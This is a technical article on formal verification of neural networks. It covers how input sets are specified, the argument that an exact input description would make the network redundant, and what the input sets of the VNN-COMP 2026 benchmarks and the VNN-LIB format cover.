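# Specifying which inputs matter in the formal verification of neural networks

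## What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as required. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find faults in software. In the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numerical settings that training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Testing a network means running it on a finite number of inputs and counting the errors, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has collected.

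A proof about a neural network covers only the inputs in a set that somebody chose beforehand. According to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. For a network that processes camera images, the model of the environment is a set of images. Choosing that set is hard, because a description exact enough to pick out every image of a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector.

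### The query and its three answers

A verification query has the form "for every x in X, the output f(x) has property P." Here f is the network, X is the input set, and x is one input, given to the network as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. P is a condition on the output, for instance that the score for "pedestrian" is higher than the score for any other label. X and P together make up the specification. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the query as the implication "if x meets the input condition, then f(x) meets the output condition." An input outside X satisfies this implication whatever the network outputs.

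A verifier is a program that takes such a query and reports a proof, a counterexample (an input in X for which P fails), or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder because nobody can run the network on infinitely many inputs. The usual method, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, is to rewrite the property as f(x) ≥ 0 and find a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no greater than any value of f on X. If that bound is at least zero, the property holds, and the verifier doesn't need to find the true minimum.

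Bounds that are quick to compute are often loose. For example, the function a + (1 − a) always equals 1, but interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, tracks only the range of each term. If a is between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − a, and interval arithmetic concludes that the sum is between 0 and 2. A verifier that had to prove the sum is less than 1.5 would return "unknown" at this point. If it splits the range of a into quarters and bounds the sum on each, the upper bound drops to 1.25, which is enough to prove the claim. Many verifiers repeat this cycle of bounding and splitting, which is known as branch and bound.

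The cycle can take a very long time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, and NP-complete means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. X is easy to specify here because it is just the interval from 0 to 1, so the long running time is a separate difficulty from choosing X.

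### Soundness

A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is valid and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It is complete if it always reaches one or the other in finite time. Both definitions follow *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because, although it may return "unknown", it never reports a false proof, which could lead people to deploy a faulty network.

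The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown" and a deduction of 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the alleged counterexample to check whether it violates the property. Some of the problems exist only to catch unsound tools. One set encodes logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance, and another hides counterexamples where the standard search methods are unlikely to find them. On the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winning tool, which gave one.

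A second gap is that most verifiers reason about real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to the attack, so a proof about a network's mathematical formula need not hold for the running program. Because these networks were built adversarially, the result does not show how often ordinary networks depart from their proofs.

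Better arithmetic would not repair a badly chosen X. A perfectly sound verifier would then return a true statement about the wrong inputs.

### Norm balls and local robustness

For images, the usual choice of X is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of one example. With the most common measure of distance, the ball around a photograph contains every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most the radius ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

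The property that goes with a norm ball is local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues state it as follows: f is robust around an example x̂ if, for every x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance and δ is a small constant. In other words, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For a classifier the condition is usually simpler: the label stays the same throughout the ball. Interest in the property grew out of the discovery that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate network change its label.

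Norm balls are popular partly because an engineer can specify one with an example image and a radius, without describing what a pedestrian looks like. The only assumption is that changing each pixel's brightness by one or two steps doesn't change what the picture shows, which is hard to dispute. The ball is also a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and verifiers handle boxes well.

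But each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. With ε at 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, a leading verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. The result is about 6,600 separate theorems, none of which applies to a new photograph unless it falls inside one of the balls. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls this the main weakness of the approach, since the specification covers robustness only around a finite set of examples.

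The balls also leave out realistic changes to a scene. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. They point out that bounded pixel noise does not capture a change in lighting or skid marks on the runway. Either can alter many pixels by far more than 1/255.

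### Why "all possible images" does not work

At the other extreme, X could be every array of pixels. This set is easy to write down, since each pixel lies between 0 and 1, and it contains every picture the camera will ever take. The problem is that it also contains arrays the camera will never produce.

A system's real inputs, those it can meet in use, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a probability model on photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels. They used it to estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible arrays are such photographs, or one in 10^4,680. They do not guarantee that the model matches the true distribution, but even if the estimate were off by a thousand orders of magnitude, an array picked at random would almost certainly be noise.

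The photographs also don't lie on a simple surface that a short formula could describe. In the same model, a picture of a small object on a blank background can vary in relatively few independent directions and remain a plausible photograph, while a densely textured picture can vary in nearly all 4,096. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the set of real inputs (the "data manifold") has no precise mathematical definition in most cases, and that people approximate it by small regions around the training examples, which again means using norm balls.

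In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) tried to prove that whenever a small classifier of handwritten digits, 10 by 10 pixels each, labels an image as a 7, its confidence exceeds a threshold. They did the same for 8. When they allowed every greyscale image, the verifier returned counterexamples that were meaningless noise. They then restricted X to images that a learned model of the digit rated among the most typical 1%, and the new counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. The network failed both times, but only the second failure was useful for improving it. This was a toy property on tiny images, but Seshia and colleagues expect the same trouble at full scale. An environment model that allows more than can happen is normally acceptable in verification, but they think that for a car in city traffic it would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless.

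A proof can also cover meaningless inputs when the network does not process images. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes-or-no input that a network receives as 0.0 or 1.0. Restricting such inputs to exactly two values takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, so people commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. The proof then also covers values such as 0.97, which correspond to neither yes nor no. The paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the general mismatch between requirements stated in human terms and the region of numbers the verifier works on.

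### A camera with two pixels

A small invented case lets one check all of this by hand. Suppose that an image has two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and that the optics of the camera are such that x1 + x2 = 1 in every picture it takes. All possible images then form a square, and the real inputs are one diagonal of it. The network is

N(x) = relu(x1 − 0.4) − relu(x2 − 0.6),

where relu(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The property is that N is above 0 whenever x1 is at least 0.7.

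Let X be the whole square. At the point (0.7, 1) the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.4, so N = −0.1. The verifier correctly returns this point as a counterexample, but the two pixels add to 1.7, so the camera never produces this image. The failures fill a small triangle, well away from the diagonal, with corners at (0.7, 0.9), (0.7, 1) and (0.8, 1).

Now let X be the real inputs. If x1 is at least 0.7, then x2 = 1 − x1 is at most 0.3, so the second term is zero and N = x1 − 0.4. The smallest value of N is 0.3, at (0.7, 0.3), so the property holds by a clear margin.

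Finally, let X be a norm ball of radius 0.05 around one image, (0.8, 0.2), so that x1 runs from 0.75 to 0.85 and x2 from 0.15 to 0.25. The second term is again zero, N is at least 0.35, and the verifier reports a proof. The proof does not extend to (0.95, 0.05), an image the camera can take. The ball covers a third of the stretch of diagonal that matters, which runs from x1 = 0.7 to x1 = 1.

The same network fails over the square but passes over the diagonal and the ball. It fails over the square because of inputs that would never arise in use. The proof over the diagonal applies to this camera, while the proof over the ball applies only to pictures close to one example.

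Widening the ball to radius 0.2 takes in every real input with x1 of at least 0.7, and the property still holds. This does not work for photographs. A ball of radius 0.5 around any photograph contains the uniformly grey image, and a network should not have to keep reporting a pedestrian there.

### Putting a generator in front of the network

Verifiers prefer boxes, and the diagonal is not a box. A generator gets round this. It is a function, written by hand or learned, that turns a short list of parameters into an input. For the two-pixel camera a single parameter z between 0 and 1 is enough:

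G(z) = (z, 1 − z).

Feeding the output of G into N gives one combined function of z:

N(G(z)) = relu(z − 0.4) − relu(0.4 − z) = z − 0.4.

The query is now whether N(G(z)) is above 0 for every z from 0.7 to 1. Its input set is an interval, the simplest kind of box, and the smallest value of N(G(z)) is still 0.3. The proof covers exactly the real inputs concerned. Each z in the interval yields a picture the camera can take, so there are no spurious counterexamples. Every real picture with x1 of at least 0.7 comes from z = x1 in the interval, so the proof leaves none out. If G reached only as far as z = 0.9, the verifier would still report a proof, but that proof would not cover the pictures with x1 above 0.9.

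Katz and colleagues applied the idea to their taxiing aircraft. The steering network reads 128-pixel images, so specifying X directly would have required defining all the pixel arrays that look like a runway. Instead, they trained a generator that produces a runway image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two latent variables meant to capture other variation in the scene. With the generator joined to the steering network, the verifier had four inputs instead of 128.

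The runway case has no rule like x1 + x2 = 1, which specifies the relevant inputs in the two-pixel case. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) observe in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system might meet in the real world, so a generative model replaces the camera. Katz and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the images their generator can produce.

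## The argument that describing the inputs already solves the task

Several researchers have argued that the difficulty Katz and colleagues met with runway images arises in all perception tasks. They reason that an exact description of the relevant inputs would already do the network's job, so anyone who needs the network cannot have the description. The argument is correct for descriptions that can be used to test whether a given image belongs to the set. It does not rule out other kinds of description that verifiers can use, though each of these leaves something unproved.

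### The argument step by step

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. The query is "for every x in X, f(x) = pedestrian", where X is the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The argument then has four steps:

1. The proof needs an exact description of X.
2. An exact description comes with a membership test, a procedure that takes any image and decides whether it belongs to X.
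3. An image belongs to X exactly when it contains a pedestrian, so the membership test is a pedestrian detector that never makes a mistake.
4. The carmaker could install the membership test in the car and leave out the network.

Stating the theorem requires a test that identifies the relevant inputs, and anyone who had that test could use it to do the task without the network. The engineers trained a network because they had no such test, so they cannot state the theorem.

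Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) give the fullest version of this argument in *CAMUS*. They split the requirement that an autonomous car must not run over pedestrians into detecting every pedestrian and avoiding every pedestrian detected. Detection has to work on all images of pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, and nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like. Anyone who could read the number and positions of pedestrians off an image without error "would have already solved the initial problem". This is true of detection, but they equate the initial problem with building a safe self-driving car, which by their own split must also avoid the pedestrians it detects.

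Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, write that the purpose of a network is to approximate a ground truth that is "otherwise not available given only the input x". Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe a "chicken-egg problem" in which people turn to machine learning because a precise definition is hard to write, and then need a precise definition to verify the result. Bollig (2026), discussing pictures of dogs and cats in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

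Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the specification impossible to express, while Geng and colleagues and Bollig call it very hard. None of them proves that a description cannot exist, and in a narrow sense one does. There are finitely many 8-bit images of a given size, so in principle a very long list could contain exactly those that show a pedestrian. But the only reliable way to compile the list is to have people look at each image.

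### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testing has an older form of this problem. Testers run a program on an input and compare the result with the correct output, which they get from a source they call an oracle. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that have no practical oracle, including those that people write because they don't know the answer. The slides *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, give the example of a test that runs a prime factorization function on 15,485,863 and has question marks in place of the expected answer. A network that diagnoses cancer raises the same problem, because a computer can generate any number of random images for it, but nobody knows the correct diagnoses.

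Manino (2023), in the lecture *A Tale of Two Oracles*, presents this argument as a "safety paradox". Exhaustively testing a black-box system would require an oracle that gives the correct output for every possible input, and if we had one, we would not need the system. He adds that in machine learning, a full set of requirements would make the learning unnecessary.

Stated this way, the paradox is too strong. People are already a good oracle for pedestrian detection, and the network is still useful because it is faster and cheaper than a person watching every frame. Testers can consult this oracle one image at a time, by paying people to label a few thousand images. A proof covers more images than anyone could look at, so the verifier would need a formula for human judgement, which it doesn't have.

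Missing specifications also occur outside machine learning. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner and colleagues (2021) call the lack of specifications in machine learning a key difference from traditional software engineering, but note that software engineers also routinely work with "iffy specifications."

### Why some tasks resist formal description

The circularity argument shows that a written definition of "pedestrian" would make the network redundant, but not that nobody can write one. That claim needs separate support, and researchers mostly offer informed judgement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider formal specifications for learned components hard, and "perhaps even impossible" when the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and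 colleagues, 2018) extends this to any network that mimics human perception. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a verification tool, still describes functional specifications as often impractical "if not impossible".

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples to convey them. The case against a written definition depends more on this empirical claim about human concepts than on the circularity argument.

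Salay and Czarnecki argue that a set of examples cannot replace a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare in the training set, and conditions on the road can drift away from it over time. Checking that the network fits the examples doesn't help either, because a trained network matches its training set by construction. They also estimate that, without a specification, carmakers could use only about half of the verification and testing methods listed in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, when the methods are weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. That estimate assumes engineers can interpret the software's inner workings, which they mostly cannot do with neural networks.

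Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest changing the problem and specifying the whole car instead of the network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues write such a requirement for an emergency braking system:

at all times, if the car is moving, then dist(car, object) > Δ,

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula is short and precise, and it doesn't mention pixels. But to prove it, one has to know what the camera would see in each traffic situation, so the images come back as part of the model of the environment. In their own work, the constraints that they derived from such formulas guided the search for counterexamples and did not amount to a specification of the network.

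### Which inputs are real, and which outputs are right

Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the theorem they cannot state with two question marks:

for every x in ?, Φ?(f(x)).

Here Φ is the property the output must have. One question mark stands for the set of inputs the camera can produce, and the other stands for the correct output on each input. The phrase "all images that contain a pedestrian" combines the two, because it both selects the arrays that are real photographs and labels them.

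A network's inputs can be easy to specify when its correct outputs are hard to specify, or the reverse. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, has a network with five numerical inputs, so engineers can state its input set as five ranges. But Geng and colleagues show that the situations in which it advises a weak left turn form an irregular region, and they consider it impractical to define such a region by hand. For a network that estimates the average brightness of a photograph, a one-line formula gives the correct output for any array of pixels, but nobody can say exactly which arrays are photographs.

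The circularity argument applies only to describing correct outputs. A perfect test for whether an array is a possible camera image would reject noise but wouldn't find pedestrians, so the carmaker would still need the network. The carmaker lacks such a test for a separate reason, which is that the real inputs have no mathematical definition. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the boundary between real and unreal inputs matters because a network should never receive an unreal input in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular output for one.

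Yang and Rinard keep the two gaps apart in their definitions. Let S be the set of relevant states of the world, G(s) the images that the camera can take in state s, and λ(s) the quantity that the network should report. An image x is a real input if it belongs to G(s) for some s in S. The correct outputs for x are

f̂(x) = { λ(s) : s is in S and x is in G(s) }.

f̂(x) is a set because different states can produce the same image. A street with a child completely hidden behind a van looks the same as that street without the child. If the network should report whether a child is present, f̂(x) contains both "yes" and "no". Yang and Rinard define the error at x as the largest distance between f(x) and any member of f̂(x), so every network has some error on this image. No test of whether an image belongs to the input set could determine the correct answer either. The carmaker has to decide what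 to require in such cases, for example that the network report only people who are at least partly visible.

### Recognising an input and generating one

The argument's weak point is the assumption that an exact description comes with a usable membership test. A generator also describes X exactly, as the set of everything it can produce. But being able to produce members of a set doesn't mean being able to recognise them.

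Factoring shows the difference. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon slides, the tester multiplies the primes 2, 3, 7, 7 and 52,673 to get 15,485,862, then runs the factoring function on the product and checks that it returns the same primes. The tester doesn't need to know how to factor, because they chose the primes themselves. This matters little for an eight-digit number, but multiplying two primes with several hundred digits each is quick, and there is no known practical way to factor the product on ordinary computers.

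The slides apply the same idea to driving. A simulator draws a scene, the network examines the picture, and the tester compares the network's answer with the scene. For a proof, the query becomes

for every s in S, Φ(s, f(G(s))),

where s lists the settings of the simulator and G(s) is now the single picture it draws. The property can refer to s directly. If s places two pedestrians on a crossing, the correct count is two, and nobody has to find them in the pixels.

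Turning the generator into a pedestrian detector would require running it backwards, from a picture to the settings that produced it. This is trivial for the two-pixel camera, because z is x1, so the network is redundant. Yang and Rinard's example is only slightly harder. Their generator draws a road seen by a camera whose sideways offset runs from −40 to 40 and whose viewing angle runs from −60 to 60 degrees. Steps of 0.1 in each give about 960,000 pictures, and a computer could compare a new image with all of them. The circularity argument more or less holds here, since anyone with the specification could estimate the camera's position by searching these pictures, though more slowly than with a network.

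Ten settings with a thousand values each would already give 10^30 pictures, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic driving simulator to have thousands or even millions of settings, so trying every combination is hopeless. Running such a simulator backwards may be intractable, but neither paper proves that it is hard, and there are cleverer methods than trying everything. Yang and Rinard report a mild form of the difficulty. They found it much easier to check whether an image lies in a box around a group of generated images than whether it belongs to the group itself, so they used the boxes when computing error bounds for individual images.

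A generator provides correct outputs by construction, but it doesn't establish which inputs are real. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns a simulator that "defines pedestrians as a certain pattern of pixels". Real pedestrians may look different. Checking whether the simulator can produce a particular photograph requires finding settings that reproduce it, which again means running the simulator backwards. The circularity argument therefore applies less clearly to generators that are harder to invert, but it is also harder to check that those generators cover the real world.

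The approach also requires knowing how the answer produces the input. This is known for a scene and its picture. The Carnegie Mellon slides describe simulation as less suitable for cancer prognosis and house prices, where the relation between input and output is unknown.

### Partial specifications

The carmaker could also prove a weaker theorem. Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification may allow several, so it doesn't determine the answer and can't replace the network. The circularity argument therefore doesn't apply to it.

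Monotonicity is a simple example, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues illustrate with loans. If two applicants differ only in that one earns 40,000 a year and the other 30,000, and the network approves the lower earner, it should approve the higher earner too. In symbols,

for all x1 and x2, x1 ≤ x2 implies f(x1) ≤ f(x2),

where ≤ orders applicants by income when everything else is equal, and orders outputs from refusal to approval. A bank can require this without knowing who will repay. The Carnegie Mellon slides add that changing only an applicant's gender should not change the credit rating, and that nobody with a credit score below 649 should get a loan. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues that people may know such requirements before they collect any data. It mentions models meant to detect Covid-19 that turned out to distinguish adults from children.

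Partial specifications can expose faults without an oracle. Manino reports tests of RoBERTa, a language model, on scoring how positive a text is. If the model scores one film review as more positive than another, the order should stay the same after "Thank you." is added to the front of both. The researchers built more than 112 million such comparisons from about 11,000 unlabelled texts, and the model violated between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how the texts were changed. Another experiment tested whether a model could classify how pairs of words were related in meaning. If it classified a and b as synonyms, and also b and c, it should have classified a and c as synonyms too. Requirements of this type failed 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the language. Some of those failures may be due to the requirement itself, since a and c can differ in meaning even if both are near-synonyms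 of b.

The weakness is that a useless network can pass. A network that refuses every loan satisfies all three of the bank's rules. The Carnegie Mellon slides give an example from ordinary programming, a test for a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The test checks that the answer is positive and divides the first number, so the answer 1 always passes.

Partial specifications do not always avoid the problem of describing real inputs either. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that moving an image's content one pixel to the right should not change whether it counts as showing a pedestrian. Suppose we require this of every possible image 640 pixels wide, and fill the vacated columns with black. After 640 moves, any image is completely black. Since each move must preserve the label, every image must get the same label as the black one, and only networks that give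 every image the same label can pass. We actually want the label to stay the same while the pedestrian remains in the frame, but to state that we have to know where the pedestrian is.

Robustness has the same problem if we require it around every array instead of around chosen photographs. We can turn any 8-bit image into any other in at most 255 steps, changing each pixel by no more than 1/255 per step. If no step may change the label, all images must share one label. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this global property intractable to verify, but we already know that it fails over all possible images for every classifier that uses more than one label. Restricting X to real inputs could break the chain, since the intermediate images need not be real. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another remedy, a form of robustness that tolerates label changes for inputs close to the network's decision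 boundary. Monotonicity needs neither remedy, and a bank can sensibly require it for every application form.

A third weakness is the vocabulary used to describe inputs. In Salay and Czarnecki's description of pedestrians, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian, and an object eight feet tall or more very probably is not. The description of the body leaves out a person in a wheelchair and would include a shop-window mannequin. It also relies on the words "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", none of which has a definition in terms of pixels. They call this the grounding problem. They suggest using a wire-frame model of the body, which people can inspect and a computer can compare with an image. Such models still learn part of their content from examples, so some of the specification would again come from training.

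### Answers that are easy to check but slow to find

A complete specification makes a network redundant only if somebody can turn it into a program that is fast enough. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out that networks trained to do conventional programming tasks such as sorting can have complete specifications. A sorted list must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the original. Fast sorting programs exist, so nobody needs a network for the job. Factoring large numbers has an equally clear specification, but all known methods are slow. A network that guessed the factors would therefore be valuable even to someone who could check each guess quickly.

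When a simple program can quickly check a network's answers, there is less need for a proof in advance, because the user can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. A proof would still help where there is no time for a second attempt. Pedestrian detection often leaves no such time, but it also lacks a quick check, since no simple program can confirm that an image contains no pedestrian.

The specification can also be a slow program that already exists, such as a trained network. Manino describes this as an "equivalence paradox". Engineers train a large network and then compress it, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The original network is the oracle for the compressed copy, and both must give the same label for every x in X. The specification fully determines the copy's output, but the copy is still useful because it takes less time and power to run.

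Checking the copy is worthwhile, since compression can change behaviour without reducing accuracy. In Manino's results for a small network that classifies iris flowers, one safety property held when the network stored its numbers with 6 or 7 bits, failed with 8 bits and held again with 9. But a copy that is proven to agree with the original also makes the original's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian. The proof also still needs an input set that leaves out noise.

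Geng and colleagues also take the specification from a trained network. They describe a class of inputs by an activation pattern, which records which neurons are on, off or left unconstrained. An activation pattern does provide a membership test, since anyone can run the network on an image and check whether the pattern occurs. They say that if a pattern covered every image of a class, and the verifier had proved which label the network gives to inputs matching the pattern, it could serve as a "machine-checkable definition of that class". For pedestrians, that definition would also be the perfect detector that the circularity argument describes, and using it would require running the network.

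## Which input sets verification competitions use

Anyone who runs a verifier has to specify an input set, even for tasks where nobody can describe the set that matters. The best record of the sets people choose is the annual competition, VNN-COMP, to which researchers and companies submit benchmarks. Each benchmark is a group of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Most of them concern small regions around individual examples.

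### How the benchmarks state X

The table groups the benchmarks by input set, based on the proposers' descriptions, whereas Ladner and colleagues group them by type of network. The last column gives the number of instances that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered correctly.

| How X is stated | Benchmarks | Instances | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes to a test image | 8 (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, vision transformers, certified training, CORA, traffic signs, VGG-16, YOLO) | 975 | 770 |
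| Ranges of physical or system quantities | 4 (ACAS Xu, aircraft component life, power grid, computer systems) | 511 | 510 |
| Regions of a state space | 2 (cersyve, drone stability) | 92 | 92 |
| Camera movement | 1 (MetaRoom) | 100 | 99 |
| Boxes around sentence embeddings | 1 (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Parameters of a generator | 3 (cGAN, LinearizeNN, distribution shift) | 153 | 152 |
| Artificial problems | 3 (SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL) | 192 | 191 |
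| Mixture of older benchmarks | 1 (ReluSplitter) | 120 | 120 |
| No description, regular track | 1 (malbeware) | 150 | 150 |
| **Regular track** | **24** | **3,373** | **3,164** |
| No description, extended track | 6 | 245 | 245 |

The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams voted for, and the extended track contains the rest. The six extended benchmarks, none of which has a description yet, are an adaptive cruise control, a traffic-sign detector, an aerospace benchmark, two variants of ACAS Xu and a system called "smart turn".

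The image benchmarks mostly use norm balls. For the vision transformers, X is a ball of radius 1/255 around a small colour photograph. The VGG-16 benchmark varies how much of the picture may change, from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

An input set defined by ranges of physical quantities is often no broader than a ball around a single input. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Many of its specifications start from one recorded set of readings and let between 2 and 16 of them deviate by 5% to 40%. The power-grid benchmark likewise starts from one pattern of electricity demand and perturbs it in a way that its proposers admit "does not exactly match physical laws". The ranges in ACAS Xu instead describe general situations, such as an intruder straight ahead and approaching.

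Only cersyve uses a whole state space. Its networks certify that a controller keeps a system safe, and the property must hold for every state within fixed bounds. The systems have two to six state variables, and the benchmark has 12 instances. In the drone benchmark, the input set X is a ring of states where a trained function V lies between two bounds. V is meant to decrease as the controller brings the drone to rest. Another small network approximates the drone's motion, and the proofs apply to that approximation.

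MetaRoom allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or to turn by a tiny angle. For safeNLP, the proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers (an embedding), and took the smallest box that contains them all. The three generator benchmarks let a few parameters vary and feed the network pictures of a vehicle ahead, a taxiway or distorted handwritten digits.

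About 2,300 of the 3,223 instances with a description, or roughly seven in ten, have an X built around one particular example, if we count the images, sentences, camera movements, distorted digits and electricity demands. Nearly half of these come from safeNLP. Proposers therefore mostly avoid having to describe all pedestrians or all sentences by choosing an example they know is real and staying close to it.

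### What the tools decided

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the regular-track instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Once somebody has written down a small X, current tools can usually say whether the property holds.

The winner decided 79% of the instances that involve pixel changes to a test image and 99.8% of the others. The image instances account for 205 of the 209 that it did not decide correctly. It left 77 of the 200 vision transformer instances undecided, even though those networks had only two or three layers. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, though the winner found counterexamples for 36.

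The number of input values alone does not explain the difficulty. MetaRoom's networks take 5,376 input values, more than the vision transformers' 3,072, but the winner decided 99 of MetaRoom's 100 instances. MetaRoom's input regions are probably easier because they cover only very small camera movements.

Even when a verifier decides an instance, the result may not apply to real inputs. On safeNLP, the winning verifier found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers somewhere between the embeddings of real sentences, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

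Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It decided 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Bak is an experienced verifier developer and one of the competition's organisers. Even so, if two people can build a near-winning verifier in two months, a shortage of good verifiers is unlikely to hold the field back for long. Using AI to build verifiers doesn't by itself determine which images X should contain.

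The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with the winner's 123. The competition credited ACT with all 200 because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 additional proofs deserve some caution.

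### How benchmarks come to be within reach

The 94% does not measure how often verification would succeed on a system that somebody wants to deploy. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask for "important real-world problems", but the teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks, so one that most tools cannot handle has little chance of reaching the regular track. That track has grown from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. More capable tools may explain the growth, but the voters have also changed.

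Proposers also adapt the networks to the tools. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. One database benchmark comes from a system where one network chooses which of several others to run. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

Some benchmarks favor instances that are hard to verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a quick bounding method could already prove robust. The certified-training benchmark has 60 instances, deliberately including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with about six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60.

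SuperSimple is an intentionally basic tool that searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, without splitting X into parts. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Simple methods can therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need more elaborate tools.

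These choices all affect how we should read the success rate, but they have nothing to do with whether X resembles the inputs a working system receives. The score depends only on answering the query as posed, so a team gets the same ten points for a proof whether X is a box of inputs with no practical meaning or covers every situation an aircraft can meet.

### What VNN-LIB can express

Proposers write their specifications in VNN-LIB, a standard file format, and supply the network in a separate file. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. It lists conditions on the inputs and outputs that would together amount to a failure, and the verifier looks for an input that meets them all. For the two-pixel camera restricted to its real inputs, the conditions would be

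x1 ≥ 0.7, x1 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 = 1 and N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.

No input meets all four, so the property holds.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix several faults in the first version of the format. The first version had no official grammar, so different tools accepted different files. It did not define precisely what a query meant, and it had no way to specify whether the verifier should reason about real numbers or rounded ones. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to compare two networks, or to put a generator in front of one, first had to merge them into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that people then verify a different file from the ones they deploy.

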